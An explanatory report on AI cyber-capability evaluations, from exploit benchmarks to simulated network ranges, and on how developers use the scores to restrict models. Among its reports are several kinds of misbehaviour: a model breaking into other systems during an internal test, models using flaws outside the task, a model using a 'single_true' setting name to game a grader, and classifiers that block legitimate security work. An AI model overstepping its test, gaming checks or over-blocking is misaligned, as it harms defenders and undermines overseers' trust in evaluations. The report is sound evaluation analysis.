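# Using cyber-capability test results to decide whether an AI model should be restricted

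## The decision and the terms it uses

AI companies test their new models for skill at attacking and defending computer systems. The tests measure how well a model can find flaws in software, turn them into working attacks, break into simulated networks and repair faulty code. The companies use the results to help decide who may use each finished model and for what purposes.

A model that scores high on cyber-capability tests can help both defenders and attackers. A programmer who asks it to look for security holes in a web shop usually owns the shop or works for the owner, but a thief can make the same request about someone else's shop. Blocking such requests for everyone would deny honest defenders a tool that attackers may soon get elsewhere, while allowing them all would help thieves. Two American companies faced this choice in 2026 and decided differently. In April, Anthropic, which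 makes the Claude models, kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release, as it announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026). In September, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra but reserved the model's most advanced cyber abilities for selected users, a plan it set out in *Path to Astra* (2026).

In April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for dangerous abilities, still described its most advanced models as too weak to pose severe cyber risks even without safeguards. By May 2026, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported complete attacks by AI models on some of the world's most widely used software. The best models in February of that year had barely managed simulations with most defences switched off. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an essay from the Washington research institute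 CSIS, Carter Musheno argues that cyber skill moved ahead of other dangerous skills because the whole operation happens online and because training favours skills that are easy to check, such as coding.

### A coffee machine with a flaw

A *vulnerability* is a flaw that lets someone make software do what its owner did not allow. For example, a coffee machine's owner may require every customer to pay, but a mistake in the software gives customers both the coffee and a refund if they press "cancel" just as the cup drops. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists more than a dozen definitions in its glossary entry for *vulnerability*. The plainest is an "error, flaw, or mistake in computer software" that results in unintended behaviour, and the loosest is "the inability to withstand adversity". Several also cover weak procedures, such as leaving the machine's service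 key in the lock, but the tests discussed here deal mostly with software.

A customer who knows about the cancel button still needs an *exploit*, a method that works, to get a free coffee. The手method specifies which buttons to press, in which order and how long to wait between presses. In real software, an exploit is a program or a piece of input that gains access or control. Someone who can make the machine freeze on demand but cannot make it pour has reached a halfway stage that security researchers call a *proof of concept*. Getting from there to an exploit can take much more work. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave several Claude models the published fixes for 18 flaws in the part of Firefox that runs web pages' scripts. Claude Opus 4.8 produced a crash for 11 of the flaws and a working exploit for two.

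Until the manufacturer learns of the cancel-button flaw, the flaw is a *zero-day*. No fix exists, so an office that keeps its machine up to date is as exposed as any other. When the manufacturer finds out, it writes a *fix*, or patch, which is new software that disables the cancel button once the cup has dropped. The flaw is then an *N-day*, meaning that it is publicly known and usually fixed, though many of the ten thousand offices will not install the new software for weeks. This delay is called the "patch gap". Publishing the fix also reveals the flaw, since anyone who compares the old software with the new can see that the change concerns the cancel button. Xiao and her colleagues therefore regard N-days as in some ways more dangerous than zero-days. Defenders used to have some time to respond, because this comparison was slow, specialist work. The WannaCry outbreak of 2017, for instance,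 came 59 days after Microsoft published the relevant fix.

More careful offices install every fix overnight and add a sensor that locks the cup hatch whenever the number of cups and the number of payments disagree. Such a machine is a *hardened target*. The cancel button alone will no longer produce a coffee, because an attacker also needs a flaw in the sensor and a way to combine the two flaws. Modern browsers have similar defences. The engine that runs scripts in Google's Chrome keeps a web page's data in a walled-off area of memory (a "sandbox"), so that one flaw does not lead straight to the rest of the browser. Success against software with such defences switched off is therefore weaker evidence of danger than success with them on.

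Suppose the coffee machine has a worse flaw than one that gives away a free coffee, and it mistakes a certain odd name for new instructions. Anyone who types that name can make the machine do anything its hardware allows, such as changing the prices, keeping a list of customers or sending messages to other devices on the office network. This is *arbitrary code execution*, which means that an attacker can run any program on the target. Many exploit tests treat it as the top grade, but how much control it gives the attacker depends on where the program runs. ExploitBench is a test that Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley built around Chrome's script engine. According to Cheng and colleagues' comparison, its top grade amounts to control of one browser tab. The attacker would need further flaws to take over the whole computer.

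### From monitoring to paused training

Most restrictions on a model leave its capabilities unchanged and control who can use which of them. They range from measures that a typical customer never notices to measures that stop the developer's own work, and a developer will normally use several at once.

Monitoring is the mildest restriction. Everyone can ask for anything, while automated systems scan requests and answers for signs of attack work and pass doubtful cases to human reviewers, who can close the account. As OpenAI describes it, relying on monitoring means accepting that the model will sometimes help a malicious user, so the monitors must catch that user before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale. This is reasonable for crimes that take hundreds of requests, but risky when a single exploit, once written, does the damage.

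With trained refusals, the developer teaches the model itself to turn down certain requests, such as a request to break into a named company's network. The boundary can differ between users. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes training the model so that it can apply a stricter boundary to users flagged as potentially high-risk, and refuse them a wider range of work that could serve either attack or defence.

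Whether a model refuses a request depends on how it interprets the conversation, and a clever user may persuade it to comply. Developers therefore also block whole topics with a *classifier*, a separate automated system that flags or stops requests and answers of a given kind. Under the rules of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), any customer may use the generally available Claude models to review code for security, find vulnerabilities in their own source code, fix known problems and sort security alerts. But classifiers may interrupt malware analysis or a check on whether an exploit works. Security professionals do both every week, so these interruptions can hinder legitimate work. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a broadly available model with such blocks, its product manager Dianne Penn acknowledged in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*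 (2026) that the company was being deliberately conservative and that the blocks would catch some legitimate security work.

Developers usually address that drawback with *trusted access*, which means vetting users and lifting some of the blocks for those who pass. Anthropic's programme has had three tiers since October 2026. Independent researchers can apply only for the lowest, Defense Access. The other two, Red Team Access (a red team attacks a system with its owner's consent, to find the weak points) and Specialized Access, are for organisations. Applicants prove who they are, describe their security work and vouch for their own security controls. By default, they must also let Anthropic retain their data to watch for misuse. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access later, and it is warier of organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they might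 pass the abilities on. Axios reports that OpenAI vets security researchers and organisations in a similar two-tier system.

Withholding a model from general release goes further, because it also shuts out people with no interest in security. A bakery, for example, could not use Claude Mythos Preview even for bookkeeping. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* explains that a general release would need safeguards both strong and precise, which neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. The standard objection is that other companies will catch up. *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, a commentary on the national-security law site Just Security, argues that "restricting release only buys time" and notes that Chinese developers have repeatedly matched American models within months. Anthropic would probably agree, since it presented the delay as a head start for defenders,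 whose value depends on how many flaws they fix before it runs out.

The strictest restrictions apply to the developer's own staff and training runs. They address a different risk, that a model with strong attack skills may break into other systems while the developer is still training or testing it, even with no malicious customer involved. This had already happened at OpenAI in July 2026, during an internal cyber test. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) lists the controls the company was adding for its next model: isolated test environments, limits on network and tool access, encryption of the model's files, and monitoring of every use in which the model acts through tools. Internal work that did not yet meet these standards had to stop. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company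 also paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run for longer. OpenAI estimated that monitoring alone takes roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored. The most severe restriction is a halt to all further development, which OpenAI's rules require for a model at the highest danger level until the company has worked out adequate safeguards.

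### From test to decision

Six steps lead from a test to one of these restrictions, though developers group and name them differently. Testers first set the model tasks, such as building an exploit for a known flaw, and count the successes. They then correct for test error, since a model trained on the answers will score too high, and a model given too little time or the wrong tools will score too low. The third step is to estimate harm by asking what a particular kind of attacker could do with the model that they could not do before. Next, the developer compares the result with a *capability threshold*, a written level of ability at which its rules require stronger protection. If the model has reached the threshold, the developer tests its *safeguards* (the refusals, classifiers, monitoring and account checks described above) by having people try to get around them. Finally, the developer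 decides whether to release the model, release it with limits or hold it back.

OpenAI's written procedure involves a lot of judgement. Every model within its scope goes through automated tests, each with a score set in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a threshold. To approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model, the testers use a version that hardly ever refuses and give it the best supporting software available. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release. The scores go to a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders, who may accept them or ask for a "deep dive", such as an examination by human experts. The group also weighs how sound the test was, so crossing the preset score is not decisive by itself. The same group reviews a second report, on the safeguards.

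The steps can overlap. Under OpenAI's rules, work on safeguards should begin as soon as a model looks likely to cross a threshold. In August 2026 the company tightened its internal controls because it "cannot rule out" the highest level for Astra. More than three weeks later, it concluded that the model had reached that level. Suspicion is a sensible standard of proof for a restriction that is easy to reverse, but it would be a harsher standard for keeping a finished model from the public.

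The developer takes part at every step, and outsiders mostly where it invites them:

| Step | Developer | Outside testers and experts | Government institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Runs most of the tests | Build public tests; examine some models themselves | Test some models before release |
| Correction for error | Reviews its own methods and results | Check results and records of the runs | Can compare the developer's results with their own |
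| Estimate of harm | Describes the attackers and harms it fears | Advise on request | Advise on risks to national security |
| Threshold | Writes it and judges whether the model has reached it | May give an opinion | No formal vote in OpenAI's procedure |
| Safeguards | Builds and attacks them | Attack them on request | Can test them by agreement |
| Decision | Decides | None | Can ask for limits; help vet some users |

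Outside checks can be substantial. For ExploitBench, Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, then gave all results and transcripts to the test's developers, who verified them. The UK government's AI Security Institute made its own assessment of Mythos Preview, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has agreements with several companies to evaluate models before release, according to Just Security. But OpenAI promises independent testing only when it judges that a release warrants it and a suitable tester is available.

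The developer's management makes the final decision almost alone. At OpenAI, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, decides and may do so without the Safety Advisory Group, whose members the leadership appoints. A board committee can review the decision, and the full board can reverse it. Governments have begun to put pressure on this stage of the process. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had asked the company to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with approval customer by customer. US officials also help review each new organisation that applies for the top tier of Anthropic's access programme.

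## What the attack tests ask a model to do

Security students have long practised on *capture-the-flag* puzzles. An organiser hides a short secret text in a small program or website that has a deliberate flaw, and anyone who breaks in can hand in the text as proof. AI testers adopted the format because the puzzles are cheap to build and easy to mark. Before April 2025, no model could solve the expert-level puzzles used by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). A year later, Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of them.

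A puzzle tests one skill, while a real intrusion involves dozens of steps on several computers and can take human experts days or weeks. AISI explained this problem in a 2025 talk, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, and described the simulated networks it was building instead. Most other testers have also moved to harder tests, which now cover finding flaws, building exploits, analysing programs without source code and moving between computers on a network. Testers usually turn off the model's safeguards.

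### Finding a flaw

CyberGym tests whether a model can trigger known software flaws, using 1,507 of them from 188 open-source projects. For each flaw, the model receives a description and the program's source code, and must write an input that sets the flaw off. For example, if a photo viewer crashes whenever a picture file gives the wrong width, the model must write a picture file with a wrong width. A grading program then opens the file and checks for a crash.

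The top score in the original CyberGym study was 20%, according to Lee and Brumley's *ExploitBench* (2026). By June 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, Claude Mythos 5 scored 83.8% and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of OpenAI's model for authorised security work, scored 85.6%, according to Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks*. These scores are so close to the maximum that the test barely distinguishes between the models, which is known as *saturation*. The research group Epoch AI attributes some of the confusion about Mythos Preview to saturated tests. On several of them, the model scored about as well as GPT-5.5, although it was much better at developing exploits.

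CyberGym's task is also easier than discovering a flaw, because the model gets a description of what to look for. Anthropic's flaw-finding test draws on OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously feeds automatically generated input to open-source programs to see what breaks. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 does substantially better on it than Claude Opus 5. SEC-bench Pro uses the crash criterion on harder targets, the script engines of Chrome and Firefox, and adds an AI judge to check that the crash comes from the right flaw. GPT-5.5 scored 63.1% on SEC-bench Pro in June, and GPT-6 Astra scored 85.4% in September.

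Models do much worse when nobody tells them where the flaw is, or whether there is one. The security firm Irregular's FrontierCyber test uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Each challenge has a concrete goal, and the model has to find its own way to reach it. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the new model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". Both did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model.

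### Turning a flaw into an exploit

Two tests published in May 2026 measure how well a model can turn a crash into a working exploit. One of them, *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), contains 898 known flaws, of which 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 are in V8 (Chrome's JavaScript engine) and 193 are in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

The model starts with the source code, the compiled program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the fix. The target runs separately, and the model can attack it repeatedly and reset it after a failed attempt. The target holds a secret text, new for each run, that only a program with privileges the model is not supposed to have can read. The model must return this secret, so it gets no credit for merely describing a plausible exploit.

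An AI judge then reads the record of each successful run to check whether the model exploited the flaw named in the task. Wang and colleagues compared two such judges with human experts on 58 runs. One judge agreed with the experts on all 58 and the other on 56. Mythos Preview retrieved 226 secrets, but it used a different flaw for 69 of them, often one it noticed while studying the intended one. GPT-5.5 used a different flaw for 90 of its 210. Wang and colleagues leave these runs out of the main score so that all models face the same tasks. The runs arguably belong in an estimate of danger, because a real attacker will use any flaw that works.

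In the main trial, each model had one two-hour attempt at each flaw, with the standard defences off. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws (17%), GPT-5.5 on 120 (13%) and GPT-5.4 on 54 (6%). None of the other four models succeeded on more than 15. Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on ordinary programs and on V8, but GPT-5.5 exploited 22 kernel flaws and Mythos Preview only 12. Wang and colleagues regard success on kernel flaws as an especially strong sign of advanced skill.

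They then repeated the successful tasks with standard defences on. Mythos Preview still succeeded on 45, GPT-5.5 on 21 and GPT-5.4 on three, while the weaker models failed on all. The defences stopped most of the exploits, but the best models got past them often enough to matter on a network with thousands of machines.

Stronger models also benefit more from a longer time limit. With six hours per flaw, Claude Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after about 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still adding successes well after the second hour. Counting the six-hour runs, the models together solved 239 of the 898 tasks. Nobody knows how many of the rest can be solved. Some flaws that crash a program cannot give an attacker control of it, so a perfect score may be impossible.

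Anthropic's Firefox 147 test resembles ExploitGym but uses a single target. The model receives the browser's script engine and crashes from 50 categories. It must copy a secret file from one folder to another, which a web page's script normally cannot do. The test leaves out the browser's sandbox and other outer defences, so success falls well short of taking over a real user's computer. In 250 trials, Mythos Preview achieved full code execution 72.4% of the time, while Opus 4.6 did so twice (0.8%).

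Anthropic also tests how much money a model can steal from smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and pay out funds. A flaw in one can let a thief empty it. Cheng and colleagues took 12 contracts from attacks reported after the start of 2026 and had models steal the funds in a simulation, with eight attempts each. Mythos Preview took $35 million, $15 million more than the next model, largely because it was the only model to exploit every contract. A dollar total is easy to understand, but it depends heavily on how much money the chosen contracts held.

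### The sixteen flags of ExploitBench

ExploitGym gives a model no credit for a partly finished exploit. Lee and Brumley designed ExploitBench to show where a model gets stuck. It uses 41 known flaws in V8 that have already been fixed, and keeps the engine's defences on. The model receives the source code, a short description of the flaw, the fix and the usual programming tools. It doesn't receive a separate input that triggers the flaw, although many of the fixes include a test that partly serves this purpose.

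Each attempt lasts up to 300 turns. A turn is one round of thinking followed by one action, such as running a command. Lee and Brumley count turns because a time limit would penalise models on slow servers, and a spending limit would penalise expensive models.

For every flaw, the model can earn up to 16 flags. A flag here is a mark for one demonstrated ability, not a secret text as in the older puzzles. The flags fall into five tiers, with tier 1 at the top:

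| Tier | What the model has shown | Flags |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Its input reaches the faulty code | 2 |
| 4 | Its input upsets the faulty version in a way that it does not upset the fixed one | 3 |
| 3 | It can control data inside the engine's walled-off memory area | 4 |
| 2 | It can read or change data outside that area | 5 |
| 1 | It can take over the program's course and run code of its own | 2 |

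A program awards the flags, with no human or AI judge. It runs each submission three times, with a different memory layout and different secret values each time, and awards a flag only if the submission passes all three runs. A submission that relies on a number copied from one run therefore fails the next. Lee and Brumley checked 615 attempts and found 429 submissions with such fixed values, none of which earned credit. The model can submit any number of times and keeps every flag it earns during the attempt.

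In the May results, all nine models reached the faulty code on nearly every flaw, which is not hard because the fix shows where that code is. Several also gained control inside the walled-off area. Only Mythos Preview regularly got out of it, reaching arbitrary code execution on 18 of the 41 flaws at an average cost of $204 per attempt. At that price, three attempts at every flaw cost about $25,000. None of the eight publicly available models reached arbitrary code execution in the standard set-up, though GPT-5.5 did so on one flaw when it ran in OpenAI's own coding software.

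In one case, Mythos Preview carried out a plan that Lee had discussed with another expert and rejected as too complex to work reliably. Even so, earning all 16 flags does not show that an exploit is ready for use in a real attack, because the test does not check whether it would work on an unknown version of the browser, avoid detection or keep its access to the computer afterwards.

The test set-up can raise or lower a model's scores. In a second series, the testing software sent the models reminders, for example to submit partial work or to carry on when they stopped early. With these reminders, GPT-5.5 reached tier 3 on 22 flaws instead of 13, but Gemini 3.1 Pro reached it on 8 instead of 16. Mythos Preview achieved code execution on 16 flaws instead of 18, and on 21 different flaws across the two series.

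### Three attempts or five

One model can have two quite different ExploitBench scores even with an identical set-up. In the June 2026 results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 averaged 10.75 of 16 flags per attempt, or 67%, but its "Cap%", the share of possible capabilities it had shown, was 78%.

Cap% is higher because it pools the attempts. If the model earns a flag in only one of three attempts at a flaw, Cap% counts the flag in full, while the average counts it as a third. Suppose a model always earns the nine flags in tiers 5, 4 and 3, has a one-in-three chance of earning each of the five tier 2 flags on any attempt, and never earns the last two flags. Its chance of missing a given tier 2 flag in all three attempts is (2/3)³, or about 30%, so Cap% counts that flag about 70% of the time.

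| Attempts pooled | Chance of catching each tier 2 flag | Expected flags | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 9 + 5 × 0.33 = 10.7 | 67% |
| 3 | 70% | 9 + 5 × 0.70 = 12.5 | 78% |
| 5 | 87% | 9 + 5 × 0.87 = 13.3 | 83% |

The real Mythos 5 will not have followed this neat pattern, but the example reproduces both of its published scores. In the example, two more attempts would have raised the pooled score to about 83% without any change in the model.

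The number of attempts matters when comparing companies' results. Anthropic's figure for Mythos 5 comes from three attempts per flaw, while OpenAI's figures come from five. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 78.5%, listed in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, roughly matches that of Mythos 5. But if OpenAI pools its attempts in the same way, Mythos 5 is probably the stronger model on this test, because it reached that score with fewer attempts. The average per attempt would be a fairer comparison, since extra attempts make it more precise without raising it.

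Pooling attempts is still useful for measuring the most a model can do, which is why Lee and Brumley chose it for their main results. It also suits cases where an attacker can practise on a private copy of the browser and so gets many tries. But an attacker may get only one try against a live target, so the reliability of a single attempt matters more there. On the flaws where Mythos Preview reached code execution, it typically did so in two out of three attempts.

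In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, so OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* described the benchmark as saturated less than four months after its publication. Because the old flaws might have been in the model's training data, OpenAI also assembled a set of 20 recent V8 flaws. Astra scored 39.0% on these, and Sol scored 11.5%.

### Analysing a program without its source code

CyberGym, ExploitGym and ExploitBench all give the model a program's source code, the version that people write and can read. Many commercial products come only in compiled form, as processor instructions without the names and comments that explain what each part is for. An attacker studying such a product, or a defender who has found a suspicious program on a company computer, must first reconstruct how the software works.

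SRE-Bench tests reverse engineering, in which the model receives compiled programs and has to work out their logic. According to noze, GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. Keeping source code secret gives little protection against a model with Astra's score, at least for programs like those in the test.

### Crossing a network

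An attacker who has taken over one office computer usually wants something on another, such as the payroll server. To reach it, they must explore the network, collect passwords, move from machine to machine and recover from mistakes. A *cyber range* is a simulated network where a model can attempt all this without harming anyone.

AISI's first widely reported range, The Last Ones, imitates a small and weakly defended company network. The attack runs from first exploration to full takeover in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing an average of 22 steps across all ten. GPT-5.5 was the second. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* points out that the network had no active defences, so nobody would notice the intruder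 and lock it out.

Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview then finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 finished it in three of ten. The rise from three to six between the Mythos versions is weak evidence of improvement on its own, because two equally good models, each with a 45% chance per attempt, would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The newer version's three successes in ten attempts on a different range, Cooling Tower, are stronger evidence, because no model had completed that range before. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system, the kind of equipment that runs a factory or power plant.

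Such attacks cost little to run. AISI measures effort in tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. According to The Decoder, a range test of 100 million tokens costs AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On The Last Ones, open-weight models were about seven months behind the best closed models. GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 came close to completing the whole simulation, so AISI needed a harder test.

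AISI also tracks progress by a model's *time horizon*, which is based on how long tasks take a human expert. A model with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds four times out of five on tasks that take an expert an hour. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models have exceeded that projection too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

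Unlike earlier ranges such as The Last Ones, Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range to date, has no weak path planted for the model to find. To succeed, a model must find a way in that the designers overlooked. AISI and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the result as an enterprise network whose designers had worked through the likely threats.

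In results published on 1 December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that it completed. An unrelated technical fault stopped that model's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, which had nearly completed The Last Ones, failed every attempt. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

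*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Both models cost roughly $10 or $11 an hour, so the newer one was cheaper because it was faster. Its quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both models now always succeed, so their results differ only in time and cost.

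The models also surprised the testers by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building or repairing their own tools instead of only applying known ones. AISI had not seen this before on its ranges. The institute considers the results consistent with OpenAI's decision to place both models at its highest level of cyber danger.

Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the models ran with their cyber safeguards off, so an ordinary customer would not get the same performance. No defenders were watching the network. Constantin also mentions a misconfiguration that gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. It is hard to tell from a single network how much each condition helped, but GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show that the range was not trivially easy.

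Irregular found a similar jump on CyScenarioBench, its test of complete attacks, which also requires the model to plan, adapt and recover from failures. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 59% of the time and Sol 27%. Unlike Zero Energy, this test can still measure improvement in a stronger model.

### The scores by model and date

The table below is most reliable for comparing models whose results were published together. GPT-5.5 has two rows because it scored 13% on ExploitGym in Wang and colleagues' May paper and 26% in the figures published with OpenAI's June announcement. The difference is most likely due to the test set-up, since Wang and colleagues allowed only one two-hour attempt and expected scores to rise with more time or more attempts. A dash means the sources discussed here give no score, or none that clearly belongs to that model.

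| Results published | Model | CyberGym | ExploitBench | ExploitGym | Other software tests | Network ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | 2% | Firefox 147: 0.8% | – |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | – | Code execution on 18 of 41 flaws | 17% | Firefox 147: 72.4% | The Last Ones: 3 of 10, then 6 of 10 (newer version); Cooling Tower: 3 of 10 (newer version) |
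| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | – | Code execution on 0 of 41 flaws (1 with OpenAI's own software) | 13% | – | The Last Ones: 3 of 10 |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 81.8% | – | 26% | SEC-bench Pro: 63.1% | – |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 85.6% | – | 39.5% | SEC-bench Pro: 69.8% | – |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 83.8% | 78% (three attempts) | – | – | – |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | – | – | 22.0% | – | – |
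| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | – | – | 30.4% | – | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 78.5% (five attempts) | 30.3% | SRE-Bench: 55.9%; SEC-bench Pro: 79.1% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | 100% (five attempts) | 42.4% | SRE-Bench: 88.0%; SEC-bench Pro: 85.4% | – |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | – | – | Zero Energy: no successes |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | – | – | – | Zero Energy: 11 of 11 completed runs |
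| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | – | – | – | – | Zero Energy: 12 of 12 |

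## Why a score can overstate or understate danger

A score that is too high can lead a developer to block work that honest defenders need, and one that is too low can lead the developer to release a dangerous model to everyone. Both errors affected well-known results from 2026. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench probably overstates its skill with unfamiliar flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol's first score on a newer set of flaws was less than half of what the model could achieve.

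### Answers in the training data

Security researchers often publish detailed accounts of old flaws, including how to exploit them, and AI models are trained on these accounts. If a test uses the same flaws, a model may reproduce an answer from its training data instead of working it out. This problem, called *contamination*, makes scores too high.

In an ExploitBench case described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra received the description and fix of a flaw from 2023 but failed to produce a working exploit. It then recalled a different flaw, from 2024, and used that one to run its own code on the target. This result is weak evidence of how well Astra can exploit a flaw it has never seen. It hardly matters to an office with an outdated browser that Astra relied on a remembered flaw, because a real attacker would use that flaw too, but the flaw would be useless against a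 fully updated browser.

In response, OpenAI assembled 20 V8 flaws from 13 Chrome releases. The flaws became public between June and August 2026, after the period covered by Astra's training data. Astra scored 39.0% on this set, down from 100% on the original test.

Contamination may explain only part of that drop, because the newer test is also harder. OpenAI counts only arbitrary code execution on it, while the original also gives marks for partial progress. The newer test's targets include official Chrome releases as well as the script engine on its own. Some of the 20 flaws may not allow code execution at all, in which case no model could score 100%. The newer score also seems to be an average over repeated attempts, since 39.0% of 20 flaws is 7.8, which is not a whole number. The original score instead pools the best results of five attempts.

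Astra found and exploited two previously unreported flaws during the newer test, which is the best evidence that it does not rely on memory alone.

A test built from recent flaws also goes out of date, because the next generation of models will probably have descriptions of the summer 2026 flaws in their training data. SRE-Bench, which tests how well a model analyses programs without their source code, should last longer. Its 262 compiled programs come from 19 originals that its developers wrote privately, so they are unlikely to be in a model's training data.

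### Graders that make mistakes

A faulty grader can make scores too high or too low. SEC-bench Pro's public grader checks whether a crash comes from the intended flaw by running the model's submission on the faulty engine, on a version with that flaw fixed and on the latest version. OpenAI found that this did not identify the cause reliably enough, which limited how high scores could go, apparently even for a perfect model.

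OpenAI now has a second AI agent read the record of the model's work and check whether fixing the relevant source files stops the crash. OpenAI has also reported the improvement to the test's maintainer.

Scores come out too high when a model satisfies the grader without doing the task. To make this harder on ExploitGym, OpenAI used an updated version of the test that keeps the model offline and stops it from installing extra software during a run. Models can still find small clues to the answer in a test. In a biology test that OpenAI has since retired, a model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some interim versions of OpenAI's models worked out that only one would, because the name of a setting in the test software included "single_true".

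Changes to a test can also look like changes in a model. Between Sol's system card and Astra's, OpenAI adjusted its ExploitBench scoring to match the public leaderboard and updated the software that runs the test. Together, these changes raised scores slightly, so the two cards' scores are not quite comparable.

### Head starts and missing defenders

Many tests give the model something that an attacker might have to find alone. The results that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 range from very high to very low, depending partly on how much help the model received:

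| Test | What the model receives | What Mythos 5 achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147 | Inputs that already crash the browser's script engine | A full working exploit in 88.4% of trials |
| CyberGym | A description of the flaw | Triggered the right flaw in 83.8% of tasks |
| ExploitBench | A description of the flaw and its fix | Code execution on more than half of the flaws |
| OSS-Fuzz | A place to feed input into the program, with no clue about any flaw | Some kind of crash on 80.0% of targets; control of the program's course on 13 of about 830 |

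The tests have different goals and targets, so the head start does not explain all the differences. But Mythos 5 took over fewer than 2% of the OSS-Fuzz targets, where it had no head start, so someone who knew only the Firefox figure would badly overestimate how often it could take over a program without one. The head start is unrealistic for zero-days but realistic for N-days, since a published fix gives a real attacker much the same help.

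Simulated networks also tend to lack defences that real ones have. Mythos 5 took over the weakly defended network in The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. AISI also tested it on Doing Life, a similar network with antivirus on every machine, outdated protocols switched off and network traffic signed to prevent tampering. As of June, no model had finished Doing Life, though the best attempts reached step 21 of 23. These basic precautions did not stop models for long. Less than six months later, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over Zero Energy, its hardest network.

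None of these networks had staff watching for intruders, so the results may overstate Astra's abilities in particular. In a set of short challenges from Irregular, Astra averaged 100% at both finding and exploiting flaws and simulated network attacks, but only 52% at avoiding detection.

Testers can sometimes settle such doubts by repeating the test under harder conditions. OpenAI asked Astra to attack a widely used browser, and after 29 hours the model had a working exploit. The company's experts then noticed that their copy of the browser lacked some of the defences in the official release. They asked Astra to adapt its exploit to that release, and it did so in another 12 hours. The first result had overstated what Astra could do at that point, but the harder test still showed that it could exploit the browser.

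### Tokens, turns and tools

Longer tests cost more, so testers limit the time, turns or tokens a model may use on each task. Until late 2025, these limits rarely mattered in cyber tests because most models got stuck early. But AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports work with Irregular showing that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allowed. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

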